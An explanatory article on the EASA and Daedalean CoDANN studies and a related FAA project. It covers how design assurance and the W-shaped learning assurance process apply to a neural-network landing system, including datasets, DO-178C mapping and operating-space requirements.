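# Design assurance for a neural network that guides aircraft landings: the EASA and Daedalean projects

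## The two studies and the certification problem they addressed

Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) is the title of two joint studies by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies civil aircraft in the European Union, and Daedalean, a Zurich company that set out in 2016 to build an autopilot able to replace the human pilot. Between 2019 and 2021, staff from both organisations studied what a developer would have to show before a regulator could accept a neural network in a safety-critical part of an aircraft. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters that a computer has adjusted to fit example data. Aviation's established methods for assuring software assume that a person wrote the rules it follows, and the staff tried to find out how much of that practice still works for neural networks, whose rules nobody wrote.

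### The projects and their standing

CoDANN I ran from July 2019 to March 2020. Its running example was Daedalean's landing system, in which a forward-looking camera and neural networks find a runway and work out where the aircraft is relative to it. The partners wrote 135 pages and published a 104-page extract. CoDANN II followed from July 2020 to May 2021 with a different Daedalean product as its example, a system that spots other aircraft in camera images. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, give their reasons for the change: traffic detection promised a safety benefit, was complex enough to stand for future products, and might help to make more autonomous aircraft possible. (Their report first came out in May 2021. The 2024 date belongs to a reissue, which, as EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN)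 II* (2024) explains, added an appendix on graphics processors that the partners had earlier held back as confidential.)

Both reports are mostly general, and the detailed evidence on the landing system comes from a third project, which Daedalean carried out with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from September 2020 to September 2021, partly in parallel with CoDANN II. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) present its results in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. The FAA put the 140-page report on its website on 23 May 2022, according to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. The project team applied the development process from the CoDANN studies to the landing system and flew the result in Florida with FAA researchers present. Balduzzi and colleagues call this the first practical application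 of the process, although Cima and colleagues mention that others had already tried it elsewhere in aviation.

The FAA project had five goals. Two were to evaluate neural networks in private flying, as a low-risk first use, and to see whether a camera could back up satellite navigation during an outage or a spoofing attack. Another was to check that the process could satisfy the intent of FAA certification. The other two were to inform future rules, including those for optional safety equipment. The title page names Daedalean as the performing organization and the FAA as sponsor, so the report is best read as the developer's account of its own system.

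The case for starting with landings rests on accident statistics. Balduzzi and colleagues cite an EASA safety review in which 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happened during landing, with approximately 20% involving human error, and perception ranked as the highest human risk factor. They also cite an older American finding that more than 90% of accidents occurred in weather clear enough to fly by eye. That finding is weaker than it looks, because private pilots do most of their flying in good weather and so would have most of their accidents then anyway, but it does suggest that a camera would usually have had a view of the runway.

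EASA ran the CoDANN studies under an Innovation Partnership Contract (IPC), not as certification projects. Under an IPC, EASA lends its expertise to a company at the conceptual stage of a new technology. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (EASA, 2020), the company gains access to technical advice and to aviation's safety culture, which matters most to newcomers, and the agency learns about the technology early enough to find gaps in its own rules. Under the current terms on EASA's *Innovation Services* page, the company applies, EASA charges by the hour, and the expected results are a judgement of feasibility, a confirmation of safety objectives where relevant, and a first set of draft policies. EASA's request form states that a company with a definite product and a preliminary design needs a different agreement, the Pre-Application Contract. Both kinds of contract lie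 outside the legal procedure that leads to a certificate.

EASA signed because it worried about what the roadmap calls "knowledge asymmetry", since the companies that would apply for approval built AI systems and its own staff did not. The industry plans it knew of in early 2020 called for the first certified pilot assistance in 2025. Daedalean needed a route to approval for products that no existing guidance covered. The partnership also let the company influence, at an early stage, guidance that it would later have to meet. Cima and colleagues write that the discussions enriched EASA's first guidance on machine learning, which the agency was drafting at the same time.

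CoDANN II, which has six authors from EASA and seven from Daedalean, carries a disclaimer that its contents are for information only, are not binding advice and create no expectations about "any future certification or approval whatsoever". The FAA attached a similar notice to the landing report, stating that the report "does not constitute FAA policy".

The publicity was sometimes bolder. When EASA (2021) announced the second report, it said the first project had shown that using neural networks in safety-critical applications was feasible. A year earlier, EASA had more accurately described the same work as resting on certain assumptions and one specific use case. David Haber, who led the first project for Daedalean, was also careful. "More work is required to bring neural networks to full certification," he said in the press release, which Airscope published as *EASA and Daedalean Created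 Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020).

### Conventional assurance of aircraft software

Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists a tolerable rate of one in a billion for a failure that could destroy an aircraft. The industry counts this rate per flight hour. Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Software also does not wear out; it fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying or writing it. Regulators therefore look at how the developer worked. Design assurance is the planned, documented work that gives confidence that the developer has found and removed errors in requirements, design and implementation.

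Three industry documents describe most of the process. ARP4754A covers the aircraft and its systems, DO-178C covers the software, and DO-254 covers the electronic hardware. Each has a European equivalent with the same content, such as ED-12C for DO-178C. Engineers usually draw the sequence in ARP4754A as a V. The developer works down the left side, breaking the requirements for the whole aircraft into requirements for each system, then for each item of equipment, then for its software and hardware. Programmers and hardware engineers build the software and hardware at the bottom. The developer then works up the right side, verifying each level against the requirements written for it.

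Tracing links the stages of the V. In an invented example, an aircraft must alert the pilot when it drifts below the approach path. One software requirement under this might be to compute the vertical deviation from a three-degree slope ten times a second. A programmer writes a function to do this and records which requirement it serves, and a tester derives test cases from the requirement, not the code. An assessor can then trace requirements to code to find missing functions, and trace code back to requirements to find code that may do something nobody intended. Testers also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, and the standard is stricter for more critical software. Tests of moderately critical software must reach every statement, while tests of the most critical software must show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself.

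The design assurance level (DAL) is a grade from A to E based on the worst effect a failure could have. A safety assessment of the whole system sets the level before software development starts. In the table below, the number of objectives comes from Rapita Systems. The effects and examples come from AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which describes the same levels in the standard's predecessor.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Example | Objectives in DO-178C |
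|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | Fly-by-wire controls | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or potentially fatal injuries to a few occupants | Fuel management | 69 |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | Communication between pilot and air traffic control | 62 |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience | Flight data recorder | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | – | 0 |

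The number of objectives increases most between levels D and C. At level C and above, a developer faces nearly the full set. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* explains that, for each objective, the standard lists activities that would meet it and the evidence that would prove it had been met.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognizes DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance, "but not the only means", so developers are not legally required to follow it and may propose another. This could allow for neural networks, provided that someone can specify what the other means would consist of.

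### Where the method fails for a neural network

The conventional method works for one part of a neural network, the program that runs it on the aircraft. This program is a series of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons, which a developer can specify, trace and test like any other code. EASA expected in the roadmap that conventional assurance would still be used at two levels, at the top to state what the function is for and at the bottom to define the hardware and core software that execute it.

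The difficulty is in the parameters. A network usually has millions of them, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that nobody can inspect or understand them individually after training, the way a reviewer can with lines of source code. No single parameter serves the requirement to find a runway in haze, so the usual tracing from requirement to code to test fails at the parameters, which determine the network's behaviour.

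Measuring test coverage helps even less. In conventional software, it reveals branches that no test has entered. A typical image network performs the same operations on every picture, so a single photograph of a meadow would run practically every line of the program, giving near-complete coverage without showing whether the network can recognize a runway. The roadmap concedes this lack of coverage analysis and suggests that formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about what a program can do, might one day compensate for it.

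The requirements are also a problem. Engineers turn to machine learning because they cannot write down, pixel by pixel, what makes part of an image a runway. The example images serve as that part of the specification, so gaps or errors in them become gaps or errors in the function. EASA gives the example of a network that distinguished pictures of wolves from pictures of dogs fairly accurately, but did so by detecting snow in the background. In ordinary code, a reviewer might have found the unwanted rule by reading it, but the roadmap notes that revealing the bias in a network may require analysing its deeper layers. Small changes to an image, some too faint for a person to notice, can also change a network's output.

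EASA concluded that existing methods could not handle the learned layers of a design and that it needed a "brand new" approach. It called this approach learning assurance, an extension of design assurance in which the developer must justify the data, the training and the verification of the result as well as the code. CoDANN I turned the idea into a development process that extends the V into a W to add a cycle of data and training. The older standards still have this gap. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a paper from February 2026, describes DO-178 as insufficient for AI-based systems for the same reason, that development now proceeds from data instead of requirements.

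### Learning from labelled images

The studies deal with supervised learning, in which engineers give the computer examples together with the right answers. Balduzzi and colleagues use standard notation, in which *X* is the set of images the camera might take and *Y* is the set of possible answers. For the network that first detects a runway, an answer is a set of rectangles, one around each runway in the image. (A second network then extracts the runway's geometry from an enlarged section of the image.) A true function *f* from *X* to *Y* gives the right rectangles for every image. The functions people have written by hand are far less accurate than a landing system needs, so engineers use a limited number of image-and-answer pairs to find a model *f̂* that comes close to *f*.

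Suppose one of those images is a photograph taken on the approach to a small airfield, and a person draws a rectangle around the runway. The photograph is *x* and the person's rectangle is *y*. The rectangle may be off by a few pixels, but the method tolerates such errors if they are small and average out to zero. A metric *m* expresses the difference between the network's rectangle and the person's as a number. If the network predicted a single number instead of a rectangle, *m* could be the squared difference. How the photograph is used next depends on which of three datasets it belongs to.

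If it is in the training set, it shapes the network directly. The training algorithm computes the network's answer, measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it, over and over, for all *n* images in the set. The quantity it drives down is the average error

E_in = (1/*n*) × Σ *m*(*f̂*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*).

A low error on the training pictures is weak evidence by itself that a network will work at a new airfield. A network with millions of parameters can reach a low error by in effect storing those pictures, and then do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting.

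Engineers use the validation images to compare candidate networks and settings, but never to adjust a network's parameters. If the errors are too large, they change something and train again. After enough rounds, they will have tuned their choices to the validation images, which is a slower way of training on them, and the error on those images begins to understate the network's error on new images.

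The test set exists for that reason. Engineers don't use its photographs until they have settled on one model, and the error they then measure is their evidence of how that model performs on pictures it had no chance to fit. Looking at the test set repeatedly and going back to improve the network would make that evidence unreliable. Cima and colleagues correct a passage in CoDANN I whose wording they call "somewhat misleading", and specify that the repeated cycle of training and validation must not involve the test set. But they allow developers to evaluate several models on it, under careful control.

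The CoDANN studies and the FAA project consider only networks that stop learning before the aircraft flies, with their parameters frozen at the end of development. A frozen network is deterministic, in that the same image always produces the same output, but EASA warns against confusing this with predictability, because it is still hard to foresee what the network will do with a new image. If a system kept learning in flight, the software on board would no longer be the software that the assessor had examined. EASA judged learning in flight incompatible with current certification processes and set it aside as a much more complex issue. Developers can still retrain a network on the ground between versions, but this produces new parameters, and the roadmap lists the treatment of such changes among the things that learning assurance would have to cover.

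## The steps of the W-shaped learning assurance process

The W-shaped process from CoDANN I sets the order of the steps in learning assurance. At the first low point of the W, developers train the network, usually on commercial computers with graphics processors. The middle peak is a check on the trained network before anyone moves it to the aircraft's own computer. At the second low point, developers rebuild the network to run on that computer. Conventional system development under ARP4754A still governs the outer tips of the W, where the developer writes requirements and later verifies them. Balduzzi and colleagues summarize the steps from both CoDANN reports.

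### From requirements to a trained network

The developer starts with the requirements for the whole system, chooses which item of equipment will contain a neural network, and justifies the choice in the design documents. The item's requirements are then divided among different people. In the landing system, the requirement to run the network on an image in under 5 milliseconds goes to software engineers, who follow DO-178C, and the requirement to identify runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away goes to the people who choose the images. The step ends with a list that allocates each requirement to software, hardware or data, and a review of the list should catch any that are missing or wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues advise against creating an item that has only data requirements, because a set of images does nothing until a computer runs the network trained on it, so nobody could verify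 the item independently.

Data management produces images that meet the data requirements. The developer first has to define the operating space, including which conditions can occur and how often. The team then collects and labels images, divides them into the training, validation and test sets, and works out how to measure coverage of the space and how to recognize an input from outside it. The errors to catch are missing conditions, wrong labels and datasets that are not independent of each other. CoDANN I takes its quality criteria from DO-200B, the standard for aeronautical data such as navigation databases. Accuracy here means small labelling errors, and completeness means enough images, sampled at random from the right distribution. Ideally, a separate team builds the test set from the written requirements. If the two teams collect different kinds of image, the requirements were ambiguous.

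In the learning process management step, the developer uses the requirements and the datasets to write a plan before anyone trains a network. The plan fixes the metrics and their target values, the network designs to try, the training settings and the ways the team may alter images to create extra training examples. Fixing the metrics and targets in advance stops the team from choosing them after seeing the results. The developer should also check in the plan that the network suits the data, since a more complex network needs more images to support the same guarantee. The targets have to follow from what the aircraft needs. For example, the landing system smooths the network's output over successive images, so the accuracy required on a single image depends on how much the smoothing will improve it.

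In the model training step, the team uses the plan and the training and validation sets to produce one candidate model and a record of how they arrived at it. The team checks for overfitting and for underfitting, in which the model does badly even on its training images. Balduzzi and colleagues give a simplified example from the network that detects runways. Their first model overfitted, with its error on the training images falling steadily while its error on the validation images rose. The team then simplified the model and altered the training images more heavily, which left a fairly large gap between the two errors and raised both. Varying the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) narrowed the gap, but the model still missed the target. A fourth attempt, with further image alterations and a lower learning rate, met the target.

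In learning process verification, the developer runs the chosen model on the test set for the first time, compares its errors with those on the earlier images, and looks for patterns. A systematic error, such as always placing the runway too high in the image, often means that some kind of image was missing from the training data. The developer also studies how sensitive the network is to small disturbances and which parts of the image it relies on. This step produces an estimate of performance on new images and a list of known failures for the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

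### From the trained network to the finished item

Model implementation turns the trained model into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. Developers convert the network to another format, and may round its numbers or remove some parameters to make it faster. This step is more likely to introduce errors than to catch them. The main safeguard is conventional assurance of the hardware and software that run the network, under DO-254 and DO-178C respectively.

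Inference model verification and integration should catch any errors introduced when the trained model was converted into the inference model. Developers measure the inference model's accuracy, check that it stays within its time and memory limits, and connect it to the surrounding software. They also analyse how the network's errors pass through that software. For example, smoothing reduces errors that vary randomly from one image to the next but does little about an error that persists through a whole approach.

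In independent data and learning verification, reviewers check the records of the earlier steps to verify that developers kept the test set out of training, that the data match the requirements, and that any differences between the inference model and the models in the training environment are explained. They cannot rely on the network's scores to find lapses, because a leak of test images into training would raise the scores. Luuk van Dijk, Daedalean's chief executive, similarly told Aviation Today that a company's own engineers should try to disprove that a system is safe before accepting it.

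In the last step, requirements verification, the developer tests the finished item against the original requirements under normal and abnormal conditions, then verifies the system that contains it. A network that meets every target in the plan can still fail this step if the team derived the wrong targets from the requirements.

Two of these steps had narrower names in CoDANN I. "Inference model verification" is now "Inference model verification and integration", and "Data verification" is now "Independent data and learning verification". Cima and colleagues trace both changes to EASA's first guidance on machine learning, from April 2021. The old names still appear in EASA slides that show the W. Cima and colleagues call one step "Learning process validation" in their list and "Learning process verification" in their diagram. EASA has updated the process further in later versions of its guidance,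 according to its *MLEAP Final Report*.

### The argument behind the steps

The steps are there to support an argument about how the network will behave in service. The FAA has published a report that sets out the reasoning implicit in DO-178C as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim to its evidence. For learning assurance, such an argument has five premises:

1. The developer has identified the operating space correctly.
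2. The datasets represent that space.
3. The trained model's error on images it has not seen stays below a known bound.
4. The bound still holds after the move to the aircraft's computer.
5. The images that reach the network in flight come from the operating space.

If all five are true, the network's average error in service stays within the bound. Engineers still have to work out how errors of that size would affect an aircraft. An average can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. For example, if haze makes up 1% of the operating space, a network could do badly in haze with little effect on its average error.

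Most of the premises require familiar kinds of evidence. To show that the datasets represent the space, a developer must analyze how the images are spread over positions, weather and airfields, and inspect the labels. Statistical learning theory provides a bound on error on unseen data that holds with a stated probability, and the developer can compare this bound with a separate measurement on the test set. Repeating the measurements on the aircraft's hardware supports the fourth premise. The fifth requires a runtime monitor that recognizes unfamiliar inputs, and figures for how many of them it misses.

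The operating space is harder to verify, because nobody has a complete list of what a camera might see. Balduzzi and colleagues describe two ways to define it, which developers can combine. Developers can list measurable conditions, such as the time of day, the aircraft's position and the brightness of the image. People can read and check such a list, but it may omit features that are hard to put into words. Developers can also collect a large number of unlabelled images and let an algorithm derive a description, which may capture more but is harder to interpret. Definitions can differ in detail even for the same application. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes a method that defined the operating space of a collision avoidance system in more detail than earlier work had.

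A mistake in the first premise can also go undetected in all the later checks. If the requirements omit the glare of a low sun on a wet runway, the training set will probably contain no such images, and neither will the test set, because the second team worked from the same requirements. The network will then score well, and the mathematical bound will be correct for an operating space that leaves out part of the real one. A monitor built from the same description might miss the problem too. Balduzzi and colleagues call misidentification of the operating space a major cause of real-world failures in machine learning systems. They propose to look for it by studying what the network relies on in an image, but flying the system in varied conditions is a more direct check because it can expose the system to conditions that the requirements omit.

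### When developers may go back

As in the V-shaped process, a developer who finds a problem during verification documents it in a problem report and returns to an earlier step. Balduzzi and colleagues allow a team to collect more training data if no model reaches its targets, or if learning process verification reveals a bias in the data. Enlarging the datasets does not by itself invalidate the process, but the developer must assess how each return to an earlier step affects the evidence already gathered.

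Teams normally repeat experiments during model training, but their records must show that the metrics, their targets and the training software were the same in every experiment. A team that relaxed a target halfway through could no longer claim to have met an objective set in advance. The records must also show what the team expected each experiment to achieve and that no test image entered the training or validation sets.

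Using the test set repeatedly does more damage. Suppose that 20 models would each get 5% of images wrong in the long run, and that a team tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically show an error rate of about 3.7% by chance. The team would pick that model and report an improvement that does not exist. Adjusting a model after each look at the test set has a similar effect, since the team keeps whichever changes happen to suit those images.

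Cima and colleagues' correction to CoDANN I concerns this danger. Their exception for testing several models under careful control is defensible because statistical guarantees can account for the number of models compared. The team has to count these models accurately and accept a weaker guarantee as the number grows.

If the single chosen model fails on the test set, the team may go back and collect more data. But the test result has influenced the design, so the same images no longer give an independent measurement. A fresh test set would restore the independence but would require more flights and labelling. Balduzzi and colleagues ask only that developers assess and mitigate the effect of such departures, so an assessor must judge how much mitigation is enough.

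The FAA project did not fully test these rules. Balduzzi and colleagues omit backward steps from their account for simplicity. They also did not build a test set, because the landing system was still at the design stage and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. They used the validation images instead during learning process verification. The team had already used those images to choose between models, so the results are weaker evidence than the process calls for.

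### How the process maps onto DO-178C

The FAA recognizes DO-178C in its circular *AC 20-115D*, under which applicants who use the standard should satisfy all the objectives that apply to their software level. The standard groups these objectives into ten tables. Balduzzi and colleagues went through each table and noted what else a developer would have to produce for a learned component.

| DO-178C table | Examples of conventional evidence | What learning assurance adds |
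|---|---|---|
| A-1 Planning | Software plans, coding standards | Plan for Learning Aspects of Certification, data management plan, standards for network design |
| A-2 Development | Requirements, architecture, source code | Dataset requirements, training and validation sets, design of the network and its training, the parameters themselves |
| A-3 Verification of requirements | Reviews, tracing to system requirements | Nothing |
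| A-4 Verification of design | Reviews of architecture and detailed requirements | Reviews of the network design and datasets, analysis of how the data cover the requirements |
| A-5 Verification of code and integration | Code reviews, automated code analysis | Analysis of the network's performance, including robustness and generalization gap |
| A-6 Testing | Test procedures and results for all requirements | Test set, results in the training environment and on the aircraft's computer |
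| A-7 Verification of the testing | Reviews of tests, report on code coverage | Reviews of the test set and results, analysis of how the test images cover the requirements |
| A-8 Configuration management | Release notes, index of versions | Nothing |
| A-9 Quality assurance | Checklists | Nothing |
| A-10 Liaison with the authority | Plans and summaries for the authority | Nothing |

Four of the ten carry over without any new output. Three of these cover storing work, auditing it and communicating with the authority, which a company can do for a file of parameters much as it does for source code. The fourth, verification of requirements, carries over because a top-level requirement for a network is still a sentence that a reviewer can compare with the system's requirements. Planning, development and design review need more documents, but developers would recognize the activities.

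The substantive changes are in tables A-5 and A-7. Nobody can review or trace learned parameters as they would source code, so the mapping relies on a performance analysis instead. A code reviewer can find a faulty instruction that would take effect only in rare circumstances, whereas a performance analysis depends on the images the team tested and on statistical inference from those images to others. The counterpart to a code coverage report identifies operating conditions missing from the test images but does not examine the inside of the network.

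Some of the additions have no equivalent in conventional practice. Programmers do not normally have to estimate a generalization gap or prove that one dataset is independent of another. The mapping covers the ten tables but not each of the 71 objectives for the most critical software, and it does not specify how the additions would vary with the design assurance level, so an applicant could not use it as a checklist.

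An applicant would have to settle those details with the authority in the Plan for Learning Aspects of Certification (PLAC). The PLAC is modelled on the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which software developers already write, and the applicant may put the PLAC's content in that document instead. The PLAC sets out how the applicant intends to meet each learning assurance objective. It must also cover objectives that arise before or after the learning process, such as explaining the system's outputs to its users and mitigating the remaining safety risks. Developers can meet some of these only at the level of the whole system or aircraft, and for these the plan must identify the means of compliance and when in development the work will happen. Balduzzi and colleagues describe what a PLAC should contain but do not present one for the landing system, since the FAA project was not a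 full certification exercise.

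## Specifying the landing system and the conditions it must handle

The W-shaped process starts with requirements, which developers cannot write until they know what the system does and where it will fly. The landing system uses a camera as its only external sensor and needs no equipment at the airfield. Two neural networks and several pieces of conventional software turn the camera's images into guidance.

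### From the camera to the glide slope

The camera takes six images a second, each 3,000 by 4,096 pixels. The first network, the runway detector, searches the whole image and outputs a rectangle around each runway, with a confidence score. It processes each image separately, so it may miss a runway in one image and find it in the next. A tracker, written as conventional software, links the rectangles over time. For each runway it runs a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts where an object will be next and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. If a new rectangle is close enough to a predicted position, the tracker adds it to that runway's track. Otherwise it starts a new track. It drops a track after a set number of images without a match, and it offers a runway for selection only once there are enough detections and the confidence is high enough. CoDANN II had already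 examined almost the same combination of detector and tracker for spotting aircraft, so Balduzzi and colleagues concentrate on the stages after tracking.

Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software finds its entry in an onboard database. It expands the rectangle to three times its size, cuts out that part of the image and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels. The second network, the runway extractor, reduces this crop to six numbers that describe how the runway's lines lie in the image. A conventional program called the pose converter uses a fixed formula to convert these six numbers into the aircraft's pose, which has three components for position and three for orientation.

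The formula needs the runway's width because, to a single camera, a runway 20 metres wide looks the same as one 40 metres wide seen from twice as far away and twice as high. The converter takes the width from the database. If that entry were 10% too small, the computed distance and height would also be 10% too small, but the angle down to the runway would still be right.

A second Kalman filter combines successive poses with a model of how an aircraft descends. The system outputs the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its horizontal and vertical deviations from the glide slope, the straight line the aircraft should follow as it descends. It corrects the height and the glide slope for any tilt of the runway. Every output comes with an uncertainty and a flag showing whether it is valid.

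The uncertainties originate in the runway extractor, which is really four networks of the same design. Each has about 2.25 million parameters, and Daedalean trained them from different random starting values. Each network outputs its own estimate of the six numbers, plus 21 more that describe the likely errors in them and how those errors are related. The system averages the four estimates. For any one of the six numbers, the total variance is

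σ² = (1/4) Σ *σₖ*² + (1/4) Σ (*gₖ* − *ḡ*)²,

where *gₖ* is the estimate from network *k*, *σₖ*² is the variance that network gives for it, and *ḡ* is the average of the four estimates. The first term is large when the image itself is difficult, for example because the runway is far away. The second is large when the networks disagree, which suggests that they had too few similar images in training. But four networks trained on the same images can also agree on a wrong answer, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that developers must justify any claim that the networks do not fail together.

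### Why the network predicts geometry

People can check geometric output, which is an advantage over training a network to turn images directly into steering commands. The six numbers determine where the runway's edges should appear in the image, so a display can draw those edges over the camera picture. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the drawn edges lie on the real ones and the database is right, the computed pose will be correct however the network arrived at it.

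A person labelling a single photograph could not say what the right steering command is, because it also depends on the wind, the type of aircraft and how the aircraft is already moving. Predicting geometry instead also leaves the later calculations to conventional software, which engineers can specify and test under DO-178C. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* divides the work similarly in its landing example, which it takes from CoDANN I. The neural network finds the runway, and a separate processing unit computes the steering cue for the pilot.

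The extractor could have predicted the runway's four corners, as the network in EASA's example does. Balduzzi and colleagues give two reasons against this. Trees or bad weather can hide a corner, and the near corners disappear from view once the aircraft crosses the threshold, the near end of the runway. A small error in one corner can also cause a large error in the pose, because the computed height depends on the angle between the runway's sidelines. For a level camera pointing straight along the runway from above its extended centreline, the relation is

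*h* = *w* / (2 tan(*θ*/2)),

where *h* is the camera's height above the runway, *w* is the runway's width and *θ* is the angle between the sidelines in the image. At a height of 200 metres, which is about right for a three-degree approach from two nautical miles away, the sidelines of a 23-metre runway are 6.6 degrees apart. An estimate one degree too small would put the aircraft about 36 metres too high. An error of that size might be hard to notice on a cockpit display, which limits how much the check by eye can establish at long range.

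The FAA project's version therefore describes the runway's lines. Two of the six numbers are the coordinates of the vanishing point, where the sidelines would meet if they continued into the distance. Three are angles that give the directions of the lines, including the angle between the sidelines. The last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold. Any visible stretch of a line shows its direction, so the estimate can still be accurate when a tree hides one corner.

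### Two uses within the same limits

Balduzzi and colleagues describe two uses. In pilot assistance (Level 1 in EASA's classification), a cockpit display highlights every suitable runway and the pilot picks one. The display then shows deviations from the glide slope, much as it would with a radio-based instrument landing system. In full autonomy (Levels 2 to 3), the flight plan specifies the runway and the deviations go to an autopilot. Another system flies the aircraft until it comes within range.

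In both uses the guidance ends 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) before the threshold, so an autonomous aircraft would need another way to complete the landing. Both uses also have the same operating limits, which reflect typical private flying under visual flight rules. An error could do more harm in the autonomous use because there is no pilot to reject it.

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
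| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 feet |
| Angle of the approach path | 2.5° to 8° |
| Sideways deviation | Up to 5° |
| Orientation of the aircraft | Up to 30° away from the runway's direction, pitch up to 20°, roll up to 30° |
| Light | Daytime, with the sun more than 5° above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 4 km |
| Season | Any |
| Runway | Hard surface, in use, clearly marked, listed in the database |

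The sideways angle allows more room than its size suggests, because it is measured from a point on the centreline two kilometres beyond the threshold. The aircraft can be about 500 metres to either side at the far end of the range and about 220 metres at the near end. The 2,300-foot limit matters only where the land falls away before the runway, because over flat ground an aircraft two nautical miles out on an 8° path would be at roughly 1,700 feet. The visibility limit is only slightly longer than the maximum distance, so in the poorest permitted weather a person at the far end of the range could barely make out the runway.

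The limits exclude unpowered approaches and most of the circuit that pilots fly around an airfield before landing. The system does not have to choose between parallel runways, because the pilot or another system does that. But it must not mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for a usable runway.

The concept in CoDANN I was broader and less precise, at least as EASA reproduces it. It covered runways and vertiports (landing sites for aircraft that take off vertically). The system only displayed information to the pilot, from cruise or a holding pattern until the decision to land or go around. EASA refers readers to CoDANN I for the details but lists some sample parameters: an altitude from zero to an unspecified maximum, an approach angle from 0° to 90°, a time of day from 6 to 21, and whether it is raining. The wide range of angles may be there for the vertiports. The FAA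 project's limits are easier to apply. For example, a limit on the sun's elevation excludes six o'clock on a December morning in Zurich, when it is still dark, but the limit on clock time allows it.

### Writing down the operating space

The limits describe aircraft, runways and weather, but the networks receive only pixels. The detector's operating space is therefore the set of all full-size images the camera could take within the limits. The extractor's operating space is the set of all crops that could result from those images and that contain a runway. A new version of the detector that placed its rectangles differently would change the extractor's operating space, even if the aircraft flew in the same conditions.

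Developers can describe these spaces with explicit parameters. Balduzzi and colleagues use six for the aircraft's pose. Others cover the sun's elevation and direction, clouds and precipitation, the season, and whether the runway lights are on. The rest describe the location: the surrounding terrain, the runway's length, width and type, and whether parallel runways are in view.

Developers need to specify how often each combination of conditions occurs, as well as a range for each parameter, because the statistical guarantees concern an average over the operating space, weighted by those frequencies. Snow-covered ground and a low sun, for instance, occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Balduzzi and colleagues say that developers should derive the joint frequencies from the intended operations, but they omit the derivation for brevity and instead show the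 distribution of the images they collected. That distribution reflects where and when Daedalean flew, and its customers might fly elsewhere.

Measures of the image itself, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, don't require knowing the weather. A program can calculate them for any image, in development or in flight, so a runtime monitor can use them too. But very different scenes can have the same values. For example, a hazy view of a runway and a clear view of a pale runway among pale fields might have equally low contrast.

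An algorithm can learn a description of the operating space from unlabelled images by compressing each image into a short list of numbers that preserves most of the differences between images. The operating space is then the region where the numbers for real landing approaches fall, though an assessor may be unable to tell whether that region includes scenes it should not. EASA's landing example uses both explicit parameters and a learned description. Reviewers compare the parameters with the requirements, and an algorithm then learns to distinguish images in the intended distribution from those outside it.

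### Turning the limits into requirements

Balduzzi and colleagues give 11 sample requirements for the software that contains the runway extractor. Each concerns the program that runs the network, the network's inputs and outputs, or the images the network must handle.

One requirement in the first group is that the software can load a network with up to 50 layers. A tester can check this by loading a 50-layer network, whatever it has learned.

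The system must also identify runways in images with a brightness between 30 and 140. This requirement is testable because it uses a numerical range instead of a word like "daylight". A program can calculate the brightness of every test image and select those within the range, including some close to each end. The developer must also specify the formula for brightness, or two testers could sort the same images differently.

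The software must also output the geometry of the runway in the image. A tester can compare this output with runway edges that people have marked by hand. The requirement does not specify how close the two must be, so the test has no pass mark until the developer adds the metrics and target values from the learning process management step.

The requirement that the network identify runways that are "completely visible in the image" is less clear. It could mean that the whole runway is within the frame or that nothing is standing in front of it. A runway with one corner behind a tree would be inside the operating space on the first reading but outside it on the second. The people collecting training images and the people building the test set could easily disagree about which reading is correct.

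### What a list of conditions can leave out

Even if every requirement is testable, the list may omit something visible in the images that affects the network. The parameters above include the runway's length, width and type but not the colour of its surface, although dark asphalt and pale concrete look very different against the same grass. The limits on contrast would cover some of that difference. Other omissions are harder to anticipate, because the network comes to rely on patterns during training that its developers may not know about.

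EASA's current guidance requires developers to define an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component, which is close to what the CoDANN studies call the operating space. EASA sets objectives for the ODD but does not prescribe a method for defining it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a response to this guidance, adopts a rule from the car industry that any attribute missing from the specification is assumed to have no effect. It adds that developers must validate these assumptions.

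In the paper's method, developers fill in a table with a row for each attribute. Each row records whether the attribute is included, its range, how its values are distributed and which sensor supplies them. To find missing attributes, developers divide the environment into layers and work through them one at a time. They also trace the signal from its source to the sensor and list everything that could alter it on the way, which for a landing camera might include haze, glare and rain on the lens. Datasets from similar applications may reveal further attributes, and experts then review the completed table for errors and gaps.

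These searches make omissions less likely but cannot rule them out, and the paper acknowledges that identifying which features influence a network is still difficult. Its collision avoidance example is also easier than landing, because the networks there use a short list of measured quantities, such as the difference in altitude between two aircraft, which can contain much less unlisted content than a photograph.

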